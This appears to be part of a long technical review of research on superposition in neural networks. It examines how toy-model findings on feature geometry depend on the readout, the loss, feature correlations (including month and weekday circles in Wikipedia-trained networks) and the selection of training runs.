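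In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) made part of this argument exact. They assume that each input activates exactly one feature and derive a closed formula for the loss that lets arrow lengths and biases vary. In two dimensions, they prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. For more than eight features, they conjecture that a polygon containing all of them is a critical point only if the number of features is a multiple of four.

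A critical point need not be the best arrangement. With six features, Chen and colleagues calculate a loss of 0.0687 for a pentagon that omits one feature and 0.0482 for a hexagon that includes all six. Most of the pentagon's loss, about 0.0556, comes from the missing feature. Both shapes are critical points, so the proof narrows down where a network might settle but does not determine where it will.

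Packing on a sphere also doesn't explain why a network with 30 dimensions divides its features into small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Elhage and colleagues point out that many solutions of the Thomson problem already have this structure. For example, five points on an ordinary sphere form a triangle around the equator and a pair at the poles, with the line through the pair perpendicular to the triangle's plane. They suggest that the network may benefit from limiting how many features interfere at once, but they don't prove it.

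The term for two active features provides some support. When both members of a pair with dot product −c are active, their combined expected error is 2c²/3 − c³/3. One overlap of −1 therefore gives an error of 1/3, whereas three overlaps of −1/2 give a total of 3/8. The ReLU limits the error in any one feature, so a few complete overlaps can produce less error than many partial ones. This is why the antipodal pair had a lower error than the triangle for three rare features. It also favours small groups more generally, but it is not a proof for 400 features.

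### Theories for larger networks

Two theory papers from 2026 tackle larger networks, though one ignores most of their geometry. The other, *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), proves that if a network's capacities add up to exactly m, its features fall into groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Within each group, the arrows form a tight frame, meaning that their squared projections add up to the same total along every direction in the subspace. Antipodal pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms are all tight frames.

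Scherlis and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that a matrix using all its capacity must have this block structure, and that each feature's capacity is then proportional to the squared length of its arrow within each group. Ivanov and colleagues add a way to identify the structure from the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, without knowing which features belong together, and they test the proportionality on trained toy networks. They also show how to identify some shapes from their symmetries. Only the simplex, the family that includes the triangle and tetrahedron, is the unique tight frame for its number of features and dimensions. In all other cases, many arrangements satisfy the theorem, and it doesn't predict which one a network will use.

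The theorem assumes that capacity is fully used, and the evidence for this is that 3,200 trained toy networks came close. These networks had 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The narrowest networks are weak evidence. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared dot product of 1/m, so 1,024 random vectors of equal length would use about 99% of the capacity of 16 dimensions before any training. They would use only about 67% in 512 dimensions, so the wider networks are better evidence. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they have verified saturation only in toy models. They also found that very sparse features were less neatly confined to one group.

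*Emergent phases of superposition* studies networks with so many features that the exact shapes formed by the feature vectors may not matter. Its main example has 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on an average input. Narrow networks split the features into two groups, one with vectors of nearly equal length and the other with vectors of almost zero length. As the network gets wider, the first group grows until it includes every feature. The network stores more features than it has dimensions both before and after this transition, so superposition is already present when only some of the features are represented.

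The split is surprising because nothing in the data distinguishes the features. A network may treat interchangeable features differently, which is another gap in the argument that equal features lead to regular shapes.

The theory treats the combined interference on a feature as random noise with a normal distribution. More active features increase the noise and more dimensions reduce it, while the cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width. Setting the two costs equal gives a critical width proportional to

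E·log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this expression is about 265, to be multiplied by a constant of order one. Trained networks with different values of E follow the predicted pattern.

Since E = np, the formula can also be written as n·p·log(1/p). At a fixed p, the number of features a network can fully represent therefore grows only in proportion to its width. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width, but adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues derived a limit of the same form from compressed sensing.

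Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a related result for on/off features and a given set of arrows, without approximating the noise. If the arrows are spread evenly enough and the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log n, the ReLU readout almost always identifies the active features. If the readout must work for every possible combination, even the best-spread arrows they study guarantee success only up to about √m active features. Their theorems show that a suitable W exists, whereas the transition theory is meant to predict the W with the lowest loss.

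The transition theory assumes mostly independent features and leaves out the fine structure of the arrows. It also covers features that differ moderately in frequency. The rarest features are stored last, and common ones get more room. This extends the pentagon experiment's result to thousands of features, but the supporting calculation is reliable only when the differences in frequency are small.

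### What is left for the trained networks to show

The calculations cover the headline findings of the 2022 model to very different degrees.

| Finding | What follows without training | What the derivation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear networks never gain by storing more than m features | Fully derived | Nothing |
| ReLU networks gain by doing so when features are rare | Derived at every width for independent, equally important, non-negative features | Which arrangement is best |
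| Importance decides which features share | Exact thresholds for two features and for the squaring model | General cut-offs for the 2022 model |
| Features switch abruptly between arrangements | Derived for a choice among fixed candidates | Some changes are smooth in the exact solution |
| Equal features form regular shapes | Polygons with four to eight corners are critical points in two dimensions | Whether they have the lowest loss |
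| Large networks use small, separate shapes | Perpendicular groups follow if the network uses all its capacity | Why it would, and which shapes it chooses |

The first two findings can be derived entirely on paper. The trained networks are more informative about the last two, because the proofs allow several outcomes and the networks repeatedly produced only a few of them. The last two findings also rely most on all features being equally important and equally common.

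## How much depends on the ReLU readout and the reconstruction loss?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the network reads its features back through a tied ReLU readout and that the loss includes the squared error on every feature. Both are design choices, and they matter because a language model has no list of features to output and isn't trained to produce one.

### Linear readouts

Without the ReLU, a network trained on squared error performs principal component analysis, which keeps the m perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Drawing on work by Saxe and colleagues on how linear networks learn, Elhage and colleagues show that one part of the loss falls as the network represents more features, while another rises with the squared overlap between each pair. Overlap doesn't help a linear network because the added interference at least cancels the gain from any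 feature beyond the first m.

The tied readout forces the network to read each feature along the direction used to store it, which can increase the error. Shi and colleagues compare tied and untied linear readouts for independent features with equal variance σ², stored as arrows of length 1 that form a tight frame. The tied readout has an expected error of σ²n(n − m)/m, and the best untied readout has σ²(n − m), which is lower by a factor of n/m. For the regular pentagon, untying the readout cuts the error from 7.5σ² to 3σ².

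A network that stores two features perfectly and outputs the average value of the other three has an error of 3σ², the same as the pentagon with an untied readout. The untied readout therefore stops overlap from increasing the error, but it doesn't make overlap better than storing only two features. A tied readout can do equally well if the network shortens the pentagon's arrows to a squared length of 0.4. So the tie matters little here, and the linear network fails to benefit from superposition for another reason.

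Part of that cause is the independence of the features. If two features always have the same value, a network with one hidden dimension and W = (1/√2, 1/√2) reconstructs both exactly without a ReLU, because it outputs their average for each. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call this linear superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and show that a linear network can recover all its features from m dimensions if the features' covariance matrix has rank at most m. So the rule that linear networks never gain from storing more than m features holds for independent features, but not in general.

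### Other nonlinear readouts

Whether a hidden layer counts as storing independent features can depend on whether the readout is linear or ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate how much of each feature's variance a readout can explain when two on/off features are stored as an antipodal pair. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each feature is on, or about 95% at p = 0.05. A researcher who tested this hidden layer with a linear probe could wrongly conclude that it had barely stored either feature.

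The Redwood team's replication showed that changing the activation function changes when features share a dimension. One reason to expect this is that a ReLU responds to the sign of its input. If the readout squared its input instead, both features in an antipodal pair would produce the same output, so the output couldn't be used to tell them apart.

In their later paper, Scherlis and colleagues compared squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) in both the 2022 model and their own model, which computes a sum instead of returning its inputs. In their own model, ReLU and GeLU also produced the pattern derived for squaring, in which features share dimensions only when they are rare enough. This is some evidence that sharing does not require a ReLU. But whenever they changed the function in the network, they also changed it in the target that the network had to compute, so each network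 had the function it needed for its task.

A more powerful readout could search for a sparse input that produces the hidden vector h. Basis pursuit, a standard method in compressed sensing, finds the input x with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy Wx = h. With a suitable W, this recovers every input with at most k active features from a width of order k·log(n/k). A single linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as k² to read every such input to within a fixed error. Leaving out constants and the linear map's logarithms, k² is 2,500 for 10,000 features with 50 active, compared with the 265 that k·log(n/k) gave earlier.

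The ReLU readout falls between them, and its position depends on whether it must work for every combination of active features. If it may fail on a few combinations, the guarantees that Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved cover many more active features. A search therefore helps most with the worst combinations and with recovering exact values. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that their model recovers features with less powerful methods than compressed sensing, since it has only one linear map and one nonlinearity. A real network has more layers and might do better, so the toy model's limits on how many features fit are not limits on deep networks.

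Even a search can't distinguish inputs that produce the same hidden vector. In the regular pentagon, features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same hidden vector as feature 2 alone at a value of about 0.62. Basis pursuit would choose feature 2 in both cases, because its total activation is 0.62 rather than 2.

### Negative values

Drawing every feature value from between 0 and 1 does more than suit the ReLU readout. It also prevents some collisions. An antipodal pair stores two features as

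h = x₁ − x₂

If features can be negative, the inputs (x₁, x₂) = (−a, 0) and (0, a) both give h = −a, so no readout can distinguish them.

If the two inputs are equally likely, the best a readout can do is output −a/2 for feature 1 and a/2 for feature 2, which gives a total squared error of a²/2. For rare features with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected loss is then about p/3. Dropping one of the features gives the same loss, so the antipodal pair no longer has an advantage.

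Signed features can still share dimensions in other ways. In a plane, each feature could have its own line through the origin. If only one feature is active, the line identifies the feature and the position along it gives the value. But each feature takes up two opposite directions, so fewer features fit at a given spacing, and a readout with one ReLU per feature can output only one of the two signs.

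Whether superposition requires non-negative features also depends on the task. In the squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues, features can be positive or negative, and the network still shares dimensions between them. It only has to output a weighted sum of squares. If two features have equal weights, a value of −a in one contributes as much as a value of a in the other, so confusing them doesn't change the output. Non-negative values are therefore essential to antipodal pairs in a network that must reconstruct its inputs, but not to superposition in general.

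### A loss that scores one feature

The 2022 loss penalises nonzero outputs for absent features as well as failures to reconstruct present ones. When features are rare, most of the terms in the loss concern absent features. Scoring only one feature would be a much bigger change than raising errors to the fourth power, which would change how much large errors count but still score every feature.

One linear variant of the toy model does this with 100 features and two hidden dimensions. Every training input contains a target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Other features may also be active, with values between 0 and 0.1, and at least one of them almost always is. The loss is the squared error on the target alone:

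L = (x′ₜ − xₜ)²

After training, the network had a direction for each of the 100 features. In the run shown, 31 features had their own output as the largest when each was activated alone. Training with only one feature active at a time could easily raise this number above 50.

A calculation shows how much the result depends on the loss. Suppose the 100 arrows have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are zero, that feature's output is exactly right, but the squared errors on the other 99 add up to 49. Dropping the feature would give an error of only 1 under the ordinary loss, so this arrangement would never be optimal for a linear network. The target-only loss excludes those 49. If no other feature were ever active at the same time as the target, all the arrows could point the same way and the loss would still be zero.

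Interference from the other features favours spreading the arrows out. If each of those features is active 95% of the time, the evenly spaced arrangement has an expected loss of about 0.045, compared with 0.082 for storing two features perfectly and guessing the average for the other 98. Superposition therefore lowers this loss without any ReLU. The score of 31 is less informative, because neighbouring arrows would be only 3.6 degrees apart. At that spacing, a feature fails the test if its neighbour's arrow is just 0.2% longer than its own, but all 100 would pass if the lengths were exactly equal.

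An interpretability researcher objected that ignoring inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy, as the researcher's own group had found with similar losses. A network's later layers must also be able to read the stored features with little interference. The designers agreed that their setting was entirely different from the linear models of 2022, and that selecting the target amounts to a hidden nonlinearity, because it filters out interference that a ReLU would have to remove. But they did not accept that this made the model irrelevant, because real networks might cope well with heavy interference, and because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, also focuses on the target.

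### Which loss is closer to next-token prediction?

A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If t is the token that actually came next, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term of the cross-entropy loss depends only on the target token's score, as noted in the paper on the linear variant. The second includes every token's score, so a high score for a wrong token increases the loss. Cross-entropy therefore penalises false positives, but much less strictly than squared error. A wrong token's score adds almost nothing to the loss if it is well below the target's, even if it is far from zero.

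The choice of loss makes a large difference when the hidden vector has only two dimensions. Suppose 100 tokens are represented by arrows of equal length, spaced evenly around a circle, and each hidden vector equals the correct token's arrow. The correct token then always has the highest score. If the arrows are about 71 units long, it scores about 10 higher than its nearest neighbours, so the softmax makes each neighbour about 22,000 times less likely. The cross-entropy loss is close to zero, even though the scores are a linear function of the hidden vector. The same arrangement would do very badly under squared error on the scores.

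Interference can still cause errors under cross-entropy. If two tokens are both plausible and the hidden vector is the sum of their arrows, the highest score goes to a token whose arrow lies between theirs, as in the pentagon. Training that penalises large weights would also discourage such long arrows. So for scoring tokens, next-token prediction lies somewhere between the 2022 loss and the target-only loss.

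Neither loss is a close match for features inside the network. A feature such as "this text is in French" has no output of its own and no correct value in the training data. Representing it is useful only insofar as it improves the network's predictions. In the toy model, the importance weights stand in for that usefulness, but the loss they scale also requires the network to return each feature's exact value, which a language model may never need.

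Researchers still use reconstruction. *Emergent phases of superposition* keeps the squared error on all features, and *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model that recovers its data to explain why larger language models have lower losses. When most features share dimensions, the toy model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its width, largely regardless of how common each feature is. The paper reports quantitative agreement with language models. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but say its mechanism has yet to be established. The matching loss curves are useful evidence, but a language model could follow the same curve without reconstructing a list of features.

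### Deriving the geometry from prediction

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives the arrangement of vectors from a prediction objective. It analyses a simplified language model in which each word and each context can have any vector. Training minimises cross-entropy with a small penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the directions of the vectors depend on a table of which words ever follow which contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis factor a centred version of this table into singular vectors, which are perpendicular patterns ordered by strength, and treat each pattern as a concept.

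In their small example, every sentence has the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. The researchers wrote the sentences, but they did not give the network a "mammal" coordinate or score it on returning one. The example therefore avoids one source of circularity in the toy model. However, the theory assumes at least as many dimensions as words, so it doesn't cover cases where dimensions are scarce.

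Word-embedding models, which learn from how often words appear near one another, allow more specific predictions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together. An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance. The trained word vectors approximately follow the strongest eigenvectors of this matrix. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The eigenvectors of a matrix with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves, and the first pair places the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues find the predicted shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language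 models.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the predicted vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the learned ones, where 1 means identical directions. The theory also covers embeddings with too few dimensions, which keep the strongest components and lose the weakest, much as the linear toy model does.

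Whether this is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. There are far more words than dimensions, so if each word is a feature, the features overlap. If each eigenvector is a feature, the stored features are perpendicular and the rest are not stored. The 2022 model has no such ambiguity, because its setup defines the input coordinates as the features in advance and its loss measures how well the network reconstructs them.

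In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested transformers, the networks behind today's language models, on data with known hidden structure. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes. Each combination of the processes' outputs became a single arbitrary token, so nothing in the data labelled the separate outputs. To predict the next token, a network must track what the earlier tokens reveal about the processes. Tracking the processes jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas tracking them separately takes two each, or ten in all.

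The networks learned to track the five processes separately. In a network with 120 dimensions, 11 accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular planes. Networks with 480 dimensions, which had room to track the processes jointly, gave similar results. When added noise made separate tracking less accurate, the networks still learned a ten-dimensional version first and only gradually used more dimensions.

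Shai and colleagues argue that this contradicts an assumption they attribute to the 2022 paper, that all concepts would be perpendicular if a network had enough dimensions. Within each plane, the vectors for different contexts overlap because those contexts lead to similar predictions, even though the network has dimensions to spare. This is good evidence that overlap can be useful in itself and that one direction per feature is too simple a picture. It is weaker evidence against superposition, because the five processes did get nearly perpendicular planes, much as features in the toy model can get their own dimensions when there are enough dimensions.

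Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the experiment to processes that influence each other and tested whether the network uses what it stores. They replaced its representation of one process with the representation from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the substituted state. This kind of intervention shows that the network relies on the information it stores about a feature, while a reconstruction loss can show only that the information is recoverable.

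The networks in these experiments develop their geometry without being trained to reconstruct their features, but the original question about scarce dimensions remains largely open. The networks of Shai and colleagues had at least 120 dimensions for processes that needed ten. A network with fewer than ten would have to drop some of the information or let the planes overlap, and we can't determine from the 2022 model which would give better predictions.

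## What changes when features are correlated, as they are in real text?

The 2022 model samples each feature independently, but features in real text are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions "December" is more likely than most to mention "Christmas". Elhage and colleagues tried a few simple kinds of correlation and wrote that correlations seem essential for understanding superposition in the real world.

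### Bundles and exclusions in the 2022 model

In a correlated set, a single random draw decides whether all the features are active or all are zero, much as fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in pictures of animals. The values of the active features remain independent. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on data with correlated features and found that the arrangement of those features depended on how much room the networks had. With enough room, the networks stored correlated features at right angles. With less room, they placed them close together, so that each feature added to the other's output. With less room still, they merged a correlated pair into one direction, which preserved the sum of their values but not the difference. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap, especially in opposite directions.

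The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension explains much of this. As before, the features are equally important and each is active with probability p, but now both are active at once with probability q. The antipodal pair's expected loss is then q/3, and the aligned pair's is p/3 − q/4.

| How the features occur (p = 0.05) | Drop one feature | Antipodal pair | Aligned pair |
|---|---|---|---|
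| Never together | 0.0167 | 0 | 0.0167 |
| Independently | 0.0167 | 0.0008 | 0.0160 |
| Always together | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.0042 |

The antipodal pair does better than the aligned pair when q/p is below 4/7. This ratio is the chance that one feature is active given that the other is. For independent features it equals p, which is why rarity seemed decisive in the earlier calculations. But two features that nearly always occur together are badly suited to opposite directions, even if both are extremely rare.

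One network had six features and two dimensions. The features came in three pairs, and the members of each pair were always active together. When the pairs were very rare, the network arranged the features in a hexagon with partners side by side. As the pairs became more common, partners moved closer and merged, until the network was doing the same thing as principal component analysis. Elhage and colleagues concluded that principal component analysis and superposition are in some sense complementary strategies, with correlation favouring principal component analysis and sparsity favouring superposition.

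In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the network had more features than dimensions. If real networks do this too, most of the overlap would be between features that are rarely active together, so active features may interfere very little with each other.

Correlations also make the arrangement of features more repeatable across networks. Elhage and colleagues had wondered whether different networks would group the same features together. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this by training ten networks on each type of data and comparing the angles between the same pairs of features. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between different networks' angles was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for paired inputs and 0.92 when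 correlations linked all the features. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. A strong pattern of correlations therefore nearly fixes which features end up as neighbours, which is largely left to chance when features are independent.

### Weekdays in a circle

Language models contain arrangements unlike the pentagons in toy models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. They grouped similar directions found by a sparse autoencoder, rebuilt each model's activations from one group at a time and plotted the results.

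An early version of that work prompted Jake Mendel to argue, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), that superposition is an incomplete account of what a hidden layer contains. If someone rebuilt the layer from a list of its features, using any set of nearly perpendicular directions, each weekday would have a direction, but the weekdays would no longer be in order. Mendel also pointed to maps of feature directions in which related features sit close together. These maps should look random if directions overlapped only because the layer has more features than dimensions, and the list of features explained everything else.

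Mendel suspected that such structure is everywhere and that researchers had noticed circles first because they are easy to spot. A circle is flat, so it shows up in a two-dimensional plot, and researchers already knew to look for circles from studying networks trained on modular addition.

One of the researchers who had found the weekday circle replied that the team had looked at about 2,000 groups of features from Mistral 7B, and only the weekdays and the months seemed clearly interesting. The researcher acknowledged that the search method or the models might explain why they found so few, and agreed that the picture of features as independent, nearly perpendicular directions was wrong.

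The published results leave this open. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of features from GPT-2 by how strongly they resisted being split into simpler features. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. Several other groups scored higher than these circles, and the team could not tell whether it had failed to interpret some of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) grouped features from Llama 3.1 8B by fitting a statistical model of which ones activate together. This method recovered structures that the researchers had already located and also found new ones, so the list from Mistral 7B is probably short partly because of the search method used.

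Mendel had allowed that a more sophisticated version of the superposition account might also specify the correlations between features. Another reader replied that this concedes the whole argument, because a full table of correlations nearly determines where the directions go. On this view, the weekday circle contradicts the assumption that features are independent, but not the rest of the superposition account. Testing this required a toy model with realistic correlations between known features.

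### Wikipedia in the same autoencoder

In March 2026, Prieto and colleagues replaced the invented features with the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words such as prepositions. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a coordinate for each word that is 1 if the word appears in them and 0 if it doesn't. This gave about 1.6 million inputs for training and 180,000 for validation.

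They kept the 2022 network, with its tied weights, its ReLU and a squared error on every feature. Its output for word i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal from word i itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other words. If words occurred independently, the interference would carry no information about whether word i is present, and the network could only reduce it and filter out what remains. In real text, the other words are evidence about word i. The network can arrange its directions so that the other words push the output towards the right value, which Prieto and colleagues call constructive interference.

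The clearest case is data that vary along no more than m directions, which a linear network with m dimensions can reconstruct perfectly. Measuring each feature from its average, the interference on feature i is then exactly

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)xᵢ

When features are correlated, the interference with a feature can be proportional to the feature itself. For example, the values of twelve features might rise and fall in turn around a circle, so that two numbers describe every input. A network with two dimensions would give each feature's arrow a squared length of 1/6, so only a sixth of each output would come from the feature's own signal. Interference from the other eleven features would supply the rest, and removing it would leave each output at a sixth of its correct value.

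In real text, a few hundred directions capture much of the variation in which words appear, but some of it always lies outside them. That remainder can make an absent word seem present, so the ReLU and a negative bias are still useful. The same network can therefore benefit from some interference and filter out the rest.

### Why small weights favour shared directions

The two ways of handling interference need weights of different sizes. To filter interference, a network has to keep each feature's own signal at nearly full strength, so each feature's arrow needs a length of about 1. The squares of the weights then add up to roughly the number of stored features, or d if the network stores all d features. A network that projects its input onto m shared directions needs much smaller weights, because their squares add up to exactly m however many features it reconstructs.

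With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, these totals are 10,000 for filtering and 200 for projecting. Weight decay, a common training setting that continually pulls weights towards zero, therefore favours the projection. A tight bottleneck also favours it, because reducing m lowers the total for projecting but not the total for filtering every feature.

This comparison is between two extremes, and a network could also store just 2m words as antipodal pairs and drop the others. Its squared weights would then add up to 2m, only twice the projection's total. Projection is also useful only if the m directions capture most of the variation in the data. Prieto and colleagues say they don't have a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, so the argument gives us reason to expect a tendency, but we need experiments to measure how strong it is.

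The first test used twelve artificial "months". Each input starts from a random point on the calendar, and months near that point are more likely to be active. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as the linear network did. From six to ten dimensions, it switched to antipodal pairs. Six dimensions are just enough to hold the twelve months in six pairs. With twelve dimensions, every month got its own direction and the circle disappeared. The correlations in the data were the same throughout, so correlations alone don't eliminate the geometry found in 2022, and they matter most when the network is too narrow to filter out interference.

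The Wikipedia networks behaved similarly. Prieto and colleagues mapped the word directions with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbours together. At 200 dimensions, words formed clear clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers trained the network with weight decay. This is good evidence that weight decay can cause clustering, though the researchers judged the clusters from maps and gave no measure of their strength. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters.

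Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, so the same thing may happen there. But the researchers who noticed clusters in a small language model in 2023 suspected that the clusters formed mainly because neighbouring features had similar effects on the next token. The autoencoder can't test this explanation because it only copies each word to its own output, so no two words have similar effects.

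### Months, the Beatles and 4,595 words

In a Wikipedia network with 1,000 dimensions, the two strongest components of the month directions formed a circle in calendar order. Applying principal component analysis directly to the month columns of the data gave the same circle. Prieto and colleagues then trained a linear readout for the months that explained 98% of the variation in which months appeared (R² = 0.98). Since the readout worked even though no two month directions were perpendicular, the months are in linear superposition.

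The circle is only part of how the network stores the months. Two dimensions could not store twelve on/off values that accurately unless the months occurred in a far more regular pattern than they do in Wikipedia. The network must be using other dimensions to tell the months apart, and the circle is the most prominent pattern in how the months overlap. As Prieto and colleagues widened the network, the circle faded and the months became nearly perpendicular, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, were still arranged in order.

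Seasonal words share these directions. "Christmas" points roughly the same way as "December", so a mention of December raises the output for Christmas. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel. This is sensible, because a full list of months is poor evidence that the passage is about Christmas.

"Beatles" relies on context even more. The network hardly reconstructs it when it is the only active word, but in real passages the R² for "Beatles" and for the band members' surnames is above 0.5. Interference improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation passages that contained it. This directly contradicts the 2022 picture, because if interference were only noise, the network would reconstruct a word best when no other word was active. When related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU hold its output down, but they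 also make the reconstruction poor when the band appears in an unusual context.

When the network reconstructs a word correctly only if related words are present, the reconstruction depends partly on those other words, so it is unclear how much the network has stored about the word itself. Prieto and colleagues found that even words with an R² below 0.3 were in sensible clusters. At 200 dimensions, the network had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although it still reconstructed many of those words poorly. Finding a concept's direction near those of related concepts is therefore weak evidence that a network represents the concept accurately.

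The same doubt applies to the count of stored words. With a threshold of 0.5 for counting a word as recovered, a network with 800 dimensions stored 4,595 words, or almost six per dimension. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and the other 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition, meaning that recovering them required the ReLU. Some of the 4,595 are probably like "Beatles", so the network can probably recover fewer words independently of context.

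Even so, the count shows that a model can store more features than it has dimensions even with the correlations of real text. Other parts of the 2022 picture did depend on independence, which made all interference look like noise and, together with equal frequency and importance, produced the regular polytopes. The ReLU still matters for storing the extra features, since a linear readout could recover only 522 words, and the total exceeds the 800 dimensions only when the nonlinear words are included.

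The Wikipedia data also differ from the 2022 data in that words are either on or off, and some are far more common than others. The contrast between months and Roman numerals suggests that frequency determines which words get their own space, so correlation can't explain every difference between the two sets of results. The twelve artificial months are a cleaner test of correlation because those features were equally common.

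### A circle that nobody designed

The month circle doesn't depend on the autoencoder, since Karkada and colleagues found it in word embeddings, which have no ReLU readout. They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from their table of Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle, in the right order, in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions.

Other words carry the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". Karkada and colleagues could rebuild the circle from the months and a handful of such seasonal words, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen". The deletion affected at most 144 of the 625 million entries in their table, which covered 25,000 words. The season influences so many of the other entries that the strongest patterns in the table barely changed.

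Storan and colleagues checked the circle of months against a control. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the predicted and learned positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The method rotates the prediction to fit the data, so some similarity is inevitable, and the shuffled result measures how much.

The circle is therefore derivable in the sense used earlier. Anyone with the word counts could predict it by linear algebra, so training the autoencoder adds little evidence that it will appear. But the counts come from Wikipedia, and no researcher chose them to produce a circle. This result is therefore built into the assumptions much less than the regular pentagon is.

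An account based on word counts also predicts that a model may have a circle without using it, and GPT-2 seems to be an example. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, and when the researchers moved its internal representation of the starting day to another point on the circle, its answers shifted accordingly. Correlations in text could explain why both models have the circle, but not how Mistral came to calculate with it. Prieto and colleagues found that circles can also arise without any correlations, in networks trained on modular addition.

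### What the bag-of-words model still assumes

The researchers still choose the features, in this case words. Words are a better choice than random numbers because they exist independently of the experiment and have natural correlations. But the network receives each word as a separate coordinate and has to reproduce those coordinates. A language model has to infer features such as whether a passage is sarcastic or whether a name refers to a city, and the bag-of-words data contain no features of this kind. The data also leave out word order, repetition and the difference between two meanings of the same word.

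The encoder is still linear, so this experiment can't test whether language models store features along directions either. The readout is still tied, and Prieto and colleagues list untied autoencoders as future work. They also tried a less restricted network, a two-layer transformer, which developed similar clusters and a circle of months. But its task was still to return a list of words, in this case the words that had appeared so far in a text.

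The choice of passage length also affects the main result. Prieto and colleagues found that with longer passages, more words are active at once but fewer directions are needed to describe most of the variation. A linear readout can then reproduce more of what the ReLU network does. Combining 20 paragraphs thus strengthens constructive interference. Networks trained on web text with ten records per input also formed clusters and a circle of weekdays, so the effect isn't confined to that setting. But many features that matter for predicting the next word, such as whether a quotation is still open, can change within a sentence. Knowing which words appear in the same 20-paragraph passage therefore tells us little about which of those features are active together.

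## What does training contribute?

Many of the results so far describe the network with the lowest loss, which an ordinary training run may not produce. To find out what training adds, we need to know how often typical runs reach the arrangements in the published pictures, and how much of the same structure appears in networks with random weights or in those with enough room for every feature.

### Picking the best of many runs

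Elhage and colleagues dropped only the worst of ten networks at each point of their two-feature phase diagram, but their pictures of how ten features line up with five neurons show only the best of 1,000 networks. Keeping only the best run turns training into a search for the optimum. If only one run in 200 reached the best arrangement, there would still be a more than 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 runs reached it, and choosing the lowest loss would put that run in the picture. The picture would look the same if every run had reached it. Elhage and colleagues write that typical solutions were often similar to the best ones, but without a count it is hard to know how much weight to give "often".

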